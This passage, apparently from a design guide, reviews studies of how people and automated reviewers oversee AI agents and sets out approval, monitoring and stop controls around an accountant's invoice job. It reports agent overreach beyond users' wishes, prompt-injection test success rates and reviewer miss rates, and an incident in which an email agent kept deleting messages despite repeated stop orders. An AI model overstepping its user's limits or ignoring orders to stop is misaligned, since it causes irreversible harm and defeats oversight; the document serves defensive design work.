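| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 |

The testers therefore added almost nothing to the reviewer. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone.

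People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The reviewer's blocking rate didn't change. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the reviewer the default. The testers didn't know the project, had nothing of their own at risk, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The unfamiliar code and low stakes probably made them less careful, while knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The accountant knows her suppliers and would be held responsible for a leak, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often she would catch a mistake.

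The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A designer needs to know how often a reviewer blocks harmless actions as well.

Anthropic found a difference in real use too. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewer. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

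### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic's engineers had earlier tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than employees wanted. It allowed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

These two rates trade off against each other. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, which on its own would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overeager ones. It then reasons at more length about the actions it flagged, which cuts wrong blocks to about 0.4% of ordinary actions but lets more bad actions through. A firm that cared more about stopping bad actions than about avoiding delays might prefer to use the quick judgement alone.

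The miss rate also varies with the test. It was 11% for the commands in the tester study. On synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic revised the reviewer. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in real work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents by hiding instructions in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with no reviewer or approval, so this result is almost entirely due to the models' own resistance. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

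Anthropic considers the reviewer a substantial improvement for people who had switched approval off, but arguably a step backwards for people who read every request carefully. It doesn't recommend the reviewer as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Anthropic also warns in the documentation that this mode "does not guarantee safety". Interactive terminal sessions on every plan nevertheless start in this mode, and in an update dated 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

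According to the documentation, Claude Code also encourages the model in this mode to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who relies on the reviewer therefore has more reason to set the limits before the work starts.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Anthropic's testers answered requests about code. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) instead studied 113 people who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

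One group had to approve every action. In another, a model either allowed an action or passed it to the participant. The last group began by setting four standing rules, which covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
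| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and requests | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap between standing rules and the automated reviewer was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

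Participants set 16 of their 140 rules to "never", 10 to "allow" and 114 to "ask", which leaves the decision until an action comes up. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

It isn't clear why this group approved so many. The people who chose "never" received no requests of that kind, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But that can't explain the whole difference, since the group blocked less overreach even when the "never" rules are counted. People who had already set rules may have treated the requests as a formality, though Yan didn't test this.

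Some participants went against their own earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, they had said how the agent should handle various examples. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an overreaching action that the agent later requested. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

The "ask" rule wasn't always a reasonable compromise. Every action that read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". The participants couldn't have known in advance that every such action would be overreach, and those who chose "ask" may have wanted to decide case by case.

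An approved overreach isn't necessarily a mistake. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have found the call useful. The money and messages were imaginary, and the four rules were very broad. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the standing-rules group, but the original randomised sample showed an even larger gap of 25 points.

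Rules about consequences can also fail because software misjudges which tools spend money or delete things. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name, description and inputs. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The study with participants used fixed, hand-checked categories, so these errors didn't affect its results.

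Yan suggests turning repeated decisions into narrower rules that the user confirms, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient but asks about new recipients. Given Salerno and colleagues' findings on fatigue, the system should show the accountant what a rule would have allowed last month before asking her to accept it.

### Why the two studies differ

People asked to approve or reject each action blocked about 60% of overreach in Yan's study, but only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 everyday actions. More than a third were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command, written as code, among routine ones that could number more than 50.

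Another difference is that Anthropic's automated reviewer could block a command itself, while Yan's model could only pass actions to the participants. It passed on all seven overreaching actions, and the participants approved them 46% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, no overreaching action would have run, but it would also have blocked three actions that the task required.

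The studies therefore agree that sending a suspicious action to a person protects the user only if that person refuses it. A designer who adds a reviewer should decide separately which actions the reviewer may block outright and which it should pass on to a person.

### A simulation of reviewer capacity

If people pay less attention with each request, asking them about more actions could make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored this in a simulation with no human participants. He chose 125 actions by coding agents, mostly difficult cases, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated person.

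This person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
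|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse at each capacity. This follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured, so the table isn't evidence that a firm should ask about 64% of actions. His simulated person also makes no mistakes at first, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulation is still useful because it shows how requests about harmless actions can use up the attention that a later request needs.

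Reviewers can disagree about which actions need approval. Turan had a model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions as each. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people might disagree more or less than this, but a firm should expect some disagreement among its staff.

### When asking pays

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 1999 that a program should compare the expected value of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes such comparisons as a classic method for interfaces in which a person and a program share control. A simple rule in the same spirit needs four quantities:

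- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches a harmful action.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action runs.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, plus the cost of asking. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 1 action in 500 is harmful and each request takes 15 seconds. The loss then has to exceed 7,500 seconds divided by *d*:

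| Chance of catching a harmful action | Asking pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.05, as for Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 42 hours of work |
| 0.136, as for the testers overall | 15 hours |
| 0.596, as for Yan's participants who approved every action | 3.5 hours |
| 0.89, as for Anthropic's automated reviewer | 2.3 hours |

These chances come from different tasks, so the table illustrates the rule but doesn't rank the people. It does show that improving *d* can help as much as choosing better moments to ask. Asking a person as accurate as the automated reviewer would be worthwhile even if the possible loss were less than a sixth of the loss that justifies asking the average tester.

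By the same rule, it is rarely worth asking a person about every action that a good reviewer has already allowed. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the reviewer had let through. If 1 action in 500 is harmful, the chance that the reviewer misses one and the person then catches it is about 1 in 88,000. At 15 seconds a request, asking is worthwhile only if the loss prevented would exceed about 366 hours of work. Six cases are too few for an exact figure, and an accountant who knew the firm might catch errors that the testers couldn't.

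### What the rule leaves out

People sometimes refuse actions they should allow. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action refused 5.9% of the ones the task required. If each wrong refusal wastes five minutes, it adds almost 18 seconds to the average time spent per request. For someone who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the loss that justifies asking then rises from 15 hours to about 33.

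A request can also hold up work for much longer than it takes to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to the task as separate drawbacks of asking. If the accountant is at lunch, the agent may wait an hour for a 15-second answer, though this matters little if it can work on other invoices in the meantime.

The rule considers each request separately, but each request can affect how carefully a person checks the others. Suppose an email to the auditor has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a loss of 100 hours. If the person would catch 17% of such errors, asking for approval prevents an expected loss of about two minutes. If 50 routine requests lower that rate to 5%, asking prevents an expected loss of only 36 seconds. The burden of a routine request therefore includes the attention it takes from the important one.

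The chance of harm also changes during a job, for instance when the agent reads a supplier's note. Firms will rarely know *p* precisely, and some losses, such as a breach of a supplier's confidence, are hard to express in hours.

Some limits shouldn't be weighed against benefits. *Proactive Service Agents* argues that even a large benefit can't substitute for authorisation. The accountant's restriction to summary totals is one such limit, so the agent may not send raw rows, however much time that would save.

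### Settings for September's invoices

The firm can divide the work as follows:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or search payments | Allow | Frequent, and changes nothing |
| Write notes and working files | Allow inside the sandbox | The accountant can discard them |
| Move payments to the right suppliers | Ask once, with all the corrections in a list | The plan leaves these decisions to her |
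| Email the month's totals | Ask, with a saved draft | Nobody can take the email back |
| Send anything else outside the firm | Never | She ruled it out |
| Anything not listed here | Automated reviewer, with blocked actions passed to her only if the agent can't continue without them | The firm can't foresee every action |

The accountant would normally answer two requests for the whole month. The firm should keep a record of what the reviewer blocks and allows, and use it to improve the settings. If the reviewer blocks the same harmless action every month, the firm can add an "allow" rule for exactly that action. If the reviewer allows something the accountant would have refused, she can add a "never" rule, which applies regardless of the reviewer's judgment.

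## Deciding what an approval request shows

If the agent still had the firm's ordinary mail tool, the accountant could receive a request to send report.csv, the harmless-looking file of raw invoice rows, to the auditor. When Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle requests, 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Neither habit would reveal the problem, which lies in what the agent did several steps earlier.

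### Violations that no single step reveals

Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if a reviewer can recognise it from the requested action alone, such as an email to a forbidden recipient. They call it *cumulative* if the reviewer has to connect the action with earlier steps to recognise it, as with sending report.csv.

Cumulative violations can also happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per order and $250 per day. It places three $90 orders, each within the order limit, but together they cost $270. In another example, an insurer refers customers with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The software checks the total when it stands at $210,000, but doesn't check again after a later document raises it to $285,000. A running total would catch the excess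 spending, and a second check just before the decision would catch the missed referral. A request to pay a supplier should therefore show the day's total as well as the amount of the payment.

Sometimes even the full trace lacks the fact a reviewer needs to decide. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance meant only for managers and human resources staff, but nothing the agent receives marks it as restricted. In a harder case, the agent reads a document meant for a partner company, then a confidential quarterly report, and sends the partner a summary of both.

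Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 cases in which they had deliberately hidden the restrictions, and each model carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59 of them. Because the restrictions were hidden, these figures don't measure carelessness, and a person who saw the same text would probably do little better. In cases like these, the approval request has to include the restriction from the firm's own records.

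### Four displays of the same actions

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval request with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one version to approve or refuse 12 actions. Half the actions broke a restriction. Each task involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and ran for up to 12 steps.

The simplest version of the approval request gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact inputs, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of every event in time order. The last contained the same facts as the log, but highlighted the relevant events and combined them in a *consequence statement* just above the buttons. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent.

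| Display | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. The log added both the user's restriction and the history, so the study can't separate their effects. An accountant who wrote the restriction herself might gain less from seeing it again.

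Unsafe approvals fell by a further 8.3 percentage points, from 39 to 29 out of 120, when the same facts were better organised. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated drop was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The statement may help a good deal, a little or not at all. By the formula given earlier for comparing test results, reliably detecting a gap of 8.3 points would take about 460 unsafe requests per display, nearly four times as many as in this study, even if every decision were independent. The evidence that the statement saves time is somewhat stronger. Compared with the log, it saved about five seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

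The statement did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Task length alone doesn't seem to be the reason, because in 12-step tasks they approved 20 of 60 unsafe actions with the log and 13 of 60 with the statement. These groups are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress too much when data passes through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better, though they haven't tested either.

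Language models have similar trouble with facts from earlier steps. *SEAM* (2026) paused agents on the page where they were about to confirm an action and asked them whether to submit or stop. The agents chose to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the deciding fact was part of the site's record and so appeared on that page, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several steps earlier. Showing the relevant facts beside the action might therefore help an automated reviewer too.

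But compared with the short description, the consequence statement doubled the time per decision and led people to approve fewer legitimate actions. If 20 of 1,000 requests broke a restriction, then at the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the statement would stop about six more violations and block about 57 more legitimate actions. The true figures could be quite different, because half the requests in the study were unsafe and people pay less attention when violations are rare. Still, the trade-off is a reason to reserve the full display for actions with serious effects, such as the accountant's two requests a month.

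### Four principles for a request

Hossain and colleagues based the consequence display on four design principles. The first is to restate the user's restriction word for word, as the plan for September does, so the accountant doesn't have to rely on memory.

A request should also show the exact action, taken from a record the agent can't alter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that when the agent writes the text of a request, the person approves only a description of the action. Even a file name can mislead, since the agent could have saved the same rows in a file named summary_totals.csv.

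As with a saved draft, the approval should cover only what the person saw, so the scaffold has to request approval again if the agent changes report.csv. Changes elsewhere can also invalidate an approval. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an approved invoice payment loses its approval because the firm blocks the supplier before the payment runs.

An approval request should also state the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. "The auditor will receive raw invoice rows" describes a result that the accountant can judge, while "Send report.csv" describes only an operation. Hossain and colleagues let the volunteers decide whether the result broke the restriction. A verdict would have given this group a fact that the log didn't contain, making the comparison unfair. A product could include a verdict, but that might discourage people from checking the evidence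 themselves.

The last principle is to link every claim to the events that support it and to say when evidence is missing. Otherwise, people may trust a wrong statement because it sounds confident. The links also make checking quicker, since the accountant can open two relevant entries instead of searching the whole trace.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request also show whether the action can be undone and how. They want permission systems to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

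### The record behind the statement

A consequence statement depends on a record of where each file came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a recorder logs the agent's actual calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's own account of them. A tracker then follows the data from file to file. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the tracker keeps the origins of every input:

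*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ),

where *L*(*z*) is the set of sources recorded for *z*. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a table of exchange rates before writing report.csv, the record lists both as sources. The file may contain nothing from the exchange rates, but this cautious rule keeps the tracker from losing a sensitive source.

Knowing where the data came from isn't enough in the accountant's case, because the permitted totals also come from raw invoice rows. The record has to show whether the agent added up the rows or copied them. This is easy to show if the agent used a tool that only calculates totals, but a general script could do either.

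Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that compares the expected effect of an important action with the user's restrictions before the agent takes it. The monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". Of 120 staged violations, it detected 107 (38 of the 40 local ones and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The staged violations were scripted variants of only 24 attacks, so they provide less evidence than 120 separate attacks would.

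They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 |
| No links between files and their sources | 48 |
| No comparison with the user's restrictions | 30 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 16 |

Without the user's restrictions, false alarms also rose from 5 to 15 out of 120, so a general warning about sensitive actions is a poor substitute for what the user said. When some events were missing from the record, the complete monitor detected only 51 of the 80. Such gaps could easily occur in a firm whose agent uses several outside services, since the monitor may have no record of what those services do with the data.

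The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, through 120 hostile tasks each, and had the monitor block every action it labelled "violation" or "unknown". Completed violations fell from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. But when events were missing from the record, blocking every "unknown" reduced the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

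Volunteers using the best display still approved 24.2% of unsafe actions. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but there is little reason to ask a person about an action that clearly breaks her own restriction when the software can block it and tell her. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the "unknown" cases instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

The study with volunteers assumed that every consequence statement was correct. In real use, the monitor will sometimes miss a violation, and the accountant may then see a reassuring statement about a harmful action. Nobody yet knows how often people would catch such an error. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

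### Earlier permission screens and warnings

Research on older software shows that people often ignore requests but can respond to well-designed ones. Android phones once listed an app's permissions on a screen just before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory in 2011. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions, and just 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android later removed this screen and now asks when an app requests sensitive data, according to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021). In *Trained to accept?*, an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, people accepted a consent dialog more blindly the more it resembled a licence agreement. Browser warnings have done better. *Alice in Warningland*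 examined more than 25 million of them and found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. An agent's request can likewise appear at the moment of the action, name a specific effect and look different from a routine dialog.

### Two requests for the same email

A poor request for the accountant's approval might look like this:

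```
The agent wants to use: mail

Send report.csv to the auditor.
Reason: The auditor needs September's figures.

[Allow]   [Always allow for this recipient]   [Refuse]
```

This request is accurate, but it doesn't show her what is wrong. The agent wrote the reason, and "September's figures" could mean totals or individual rows. A hurried click on "Always allow" would also let the agent send the auditor other files without asking.

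A better request would use the monitor's record:

```
Email 2,000 invoice rows to the auditor?

Your limit: "Summary totals only."

If you allow this, the auditor will receive raw invoice rows.
  Step 31: the agent copied 2,000 rows from the accounts.  [open]
  Step 32: it saved them as report.csv.                    [open]

To:     the auditor's address on file
File:   report.csv  [open]
        First row: 4471, O'Neill Ltd, delivery, 40.00
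Undo:   not possible after sending

[Refuse this email]   [Never send invoice rows]   [Send]
```

The restriction and the effect come first because many people won't read every line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The request has two refusal options so that the accountant can reject either this email or the whole approach.

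In this case, the first row of the file alone would reveal the problem, so a preview is worth adding even if the firm has no monitor. A preview is less useful for a document such as Wu and Gong's combined summary, because the text doesn't show that some of the figures came from a confidential report. To see that, the accountant needs the links to the sources.

If the agent had created report.csv with a script that the recorder couldn't follow, the request should include the message "The record does not show where these rows came from." If the file really contained only totals, the same layout could show the total for each supplier and a note that the file contains no invoice rows.

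## Following the work, stopping it and checking the result

The accountant normally answers two approval requests in September's job. Between the two requests, the agent may work for an hour without her input. She can watch it, interrupt it, or leave it alone and check what it produced.

### What to show while the agent works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an idea of how long people leave a coding agent to work. It defines a turn as everything Claude Code does between starting work and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

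The accountant can wait through a 45-second turn, but she is unlikely to watch for 45 minutes, which is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could watch a quiet display effectively. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed twelve people using Magentic-UI, the system with editable plans. Eight wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later. A live display therefore has to make sense to someone who has missed the last twenty minutes.

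Magentic-UI showed twelve people the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, the live browser and a series of screenshots. Nine of the twelve found the material too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Three wanted to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

A shorter display for the invoices could look like this:

```
September's invoices          Working for 14 min      [Pause]  [Stop]

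Now      Step 2 of 4: finding the cause of mismatch 17 of 62
Changed  Also searched August's payments, which the plan
         does not mention                                    [open]
Unsure   Agent's note: invoice 4502 may be a duplicate.
         No change made.                                     [open]

141 other actions, none of which changed anything            [show]
```

The scaffold can fill in most of this from its own records. It can get the current step from the plan and the latest tool call, and it can find departures from the plan by comparing each call's tool and dates with the step the call belongs to. Only the "Unsure" line depends on the model, so an empty line doesn't mean every match is certain. Some evidence suggests that models recognise difficulty. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks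 as on the simplest ones, but cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Routine reads, raw output and old screenshots can stay collapsed. An action that changes the accounts, sends something out or keeps failing should stay visible, even if it was part of the plan.

### What supervisors miss on the page

Watching an agent also changes what a person notices. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are deceptive designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data, that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people did tasks on eight of the sites alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight.

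The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement. The table gives the percentage of people who avoided the trick.

| Trick | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | Stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | Stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
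| Forced communication or disclosure | Stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | Stopped to ask | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | Stopped to ask | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 | Avoided all 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but in their results the avoidance rate rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Each condition had about eleven people per task, so one person's choice moves a rate by nine points.

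The supervisors did worst on exactly the five tasks where Operator, working alone, had stopped to ask. When it asked, the decision went back to a person, who often let the trick through. Operator was the most careful of the six agents tested. Agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six of the 16 tricks. Two of them noticed the ticked box but left it ticked. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

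Some of the gain from supervision came from stopping tasks early. People often ended a run when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided a trick they hadn't noticed. A firm would count some of those runs as unfinished work.

The supervisors' attention tended to follow the agent. Several looked only at the product it had chosen, and two looked only at the tab it had open. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors avoided more tricks than when they worked alone but recognised slightly fewer. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

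The layout made supervision harder. Operator's plan appeared in one panel and its actions in another, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest product.

Tang and colleagues recommend putting explanations and highlights on the live page, beside the action they concern. They also want the agent to show which options it considered and which parts of the page it read. If three payments could match O'Neill's invoice, the accountant should see all three when the agent picks one. Otherwise she will probably check only whether the chosen payment looks plausible, without knowing there were others.

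### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic also measured how Claude Code users' habits change with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, roughly 20% of sessions ran with fully automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That would be an improvement if they stepped in at the right moments. But interruptions would rise even if nobody got better at supervising. A user who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing a request. Once she turns the requests off, she can correct it only by interrupting. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new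 users begin with approval requests because those were the default. People who found the agent hard to manage may also have given up long before their 750th session.

Users interrupted agents for various reasons in Anthropic's sample, which Claude classified, and many interruptions had nothing to do with catching an error. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

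Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions can rise or fall because users' attention has changed or because the agent's performance has. To determine which, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful actions people stopped in time and how many they let pass.

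Programmers also have an advantage over the accountant because they can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift towards monitoring to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

### An agent that kept deleting email

Interrupting an agent helps only if it stops. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then gave the agent her real inbox. Her posts about what happened next appear on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

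Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot she posted shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete old messages. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer running it. In a later message, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine. The agent replied with an apology and a promise that it wouldn't happen again.

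According to Yue, the real inbox was too large for the agent's history, so the scaffold replaced earlier parts of the history with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*, and her instruction was lost. The test inbox had been too small to trigger compaction, so the problem did not appear during weeks of successful testing.

Her restriction existed only as text, so it worked only if the model received and obeyed it. If the scaffold had stored it as an "ask" rule for deleting messages, compaction could not have removed it. The same applies to the accountant's limit on what the auditor may receive.

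Her attempts to stop the agent also went through the chat. The day after her posts, the release notes for a test version listed new phrases that the program would recognise as orders to abort, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, but the phrases closely match hers. The earlier version had probably passed such messages to the model as ordinary text, so whether the agent stopped depended on the model's response.

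The fix still depends on wording. OpenClaw now lists twenty English phrases that abort a run, but only if the phrase is the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, though many people would type it. A stop button avoids this problem. OpenClaw's *slash commands* describes another reliable method, in which the program around the model, rather than the model, handles commands that begin with a slash.

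The design lesson is that software outside the model has to enforce a stop. For the accountant's agent, the sequence could be:

1. She presses Stop on her phone, which contacts the scaffold directly.
2. The scaffold refuses any further tool calls and discards those still waiting.
3. It ends commands that are already running, along with any other agents that this one started.
4. It suspends the agent's access to the accounts and the mail.
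5. It shows her the last completed action and anything left half done.

The fourth step matters because a script can keep running on another computer after the scaffold has stopped, and because the scaffold itself may hang. The agent should therefore have its own login to the accounts and the mail, so that the firm can disable that login from any device without locking out the accountant.

An abrupt stop can do damage too. Suppose moving a payment means removing it from one supplier and then adding it to another. If the scaffold ends the command between these two steps, the payment disappears from the accounts. The tool should make both changes or neither, so that stopping is safe at any moment.

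### Pausing, redirecting, taking over and handing back

Most interruptions are less urgent than Yue's, and ending the whole run would waste good work. A designer can offer several milder controls:

| Control | What the scaffold does | When the accountant might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Lets the current action finish and starts no others | She wants to see why the agent searched August's payments |
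| Redirect | Adds her new instruction before the model's next action | She is disputing Harbour Print's invoice and wants the agent to leave it alone |
| Take over | Blocks the agent's actions while she works | She would rather correct a payment herself |
| Hand back | Gives the agent the current state and a list of her changes | She has corrected the payment and wants the agent to continue |

Handing control back to the agent needs the most care, because the agent's history describes the accounts as they were before she took over. If she has moved the 360.00 payment to O'Neill, the old search result is still in the history, so the agent may report the mismatch again or try to correct it a second time. The scaffold should mark the old result as out of date and have the agent search again.

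A redirection can correct one step or set a lasting limit. "Leave Harbour Print alone" applies to the rest of the job, so the scaffold should add it to the plan, where compaction can't remove it. The display should also confirm when the agent has received the instruction, because the model won't receive a message sent during a long command until that command ends.

Four of the people Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed wanted to return to the step where an error occurred, correct it and continue from there. This avoids repeating the earlier work, but every later step that relied on the error has to run again. For the invoices, the scaffold could restore a snapshot of the working files from that step.

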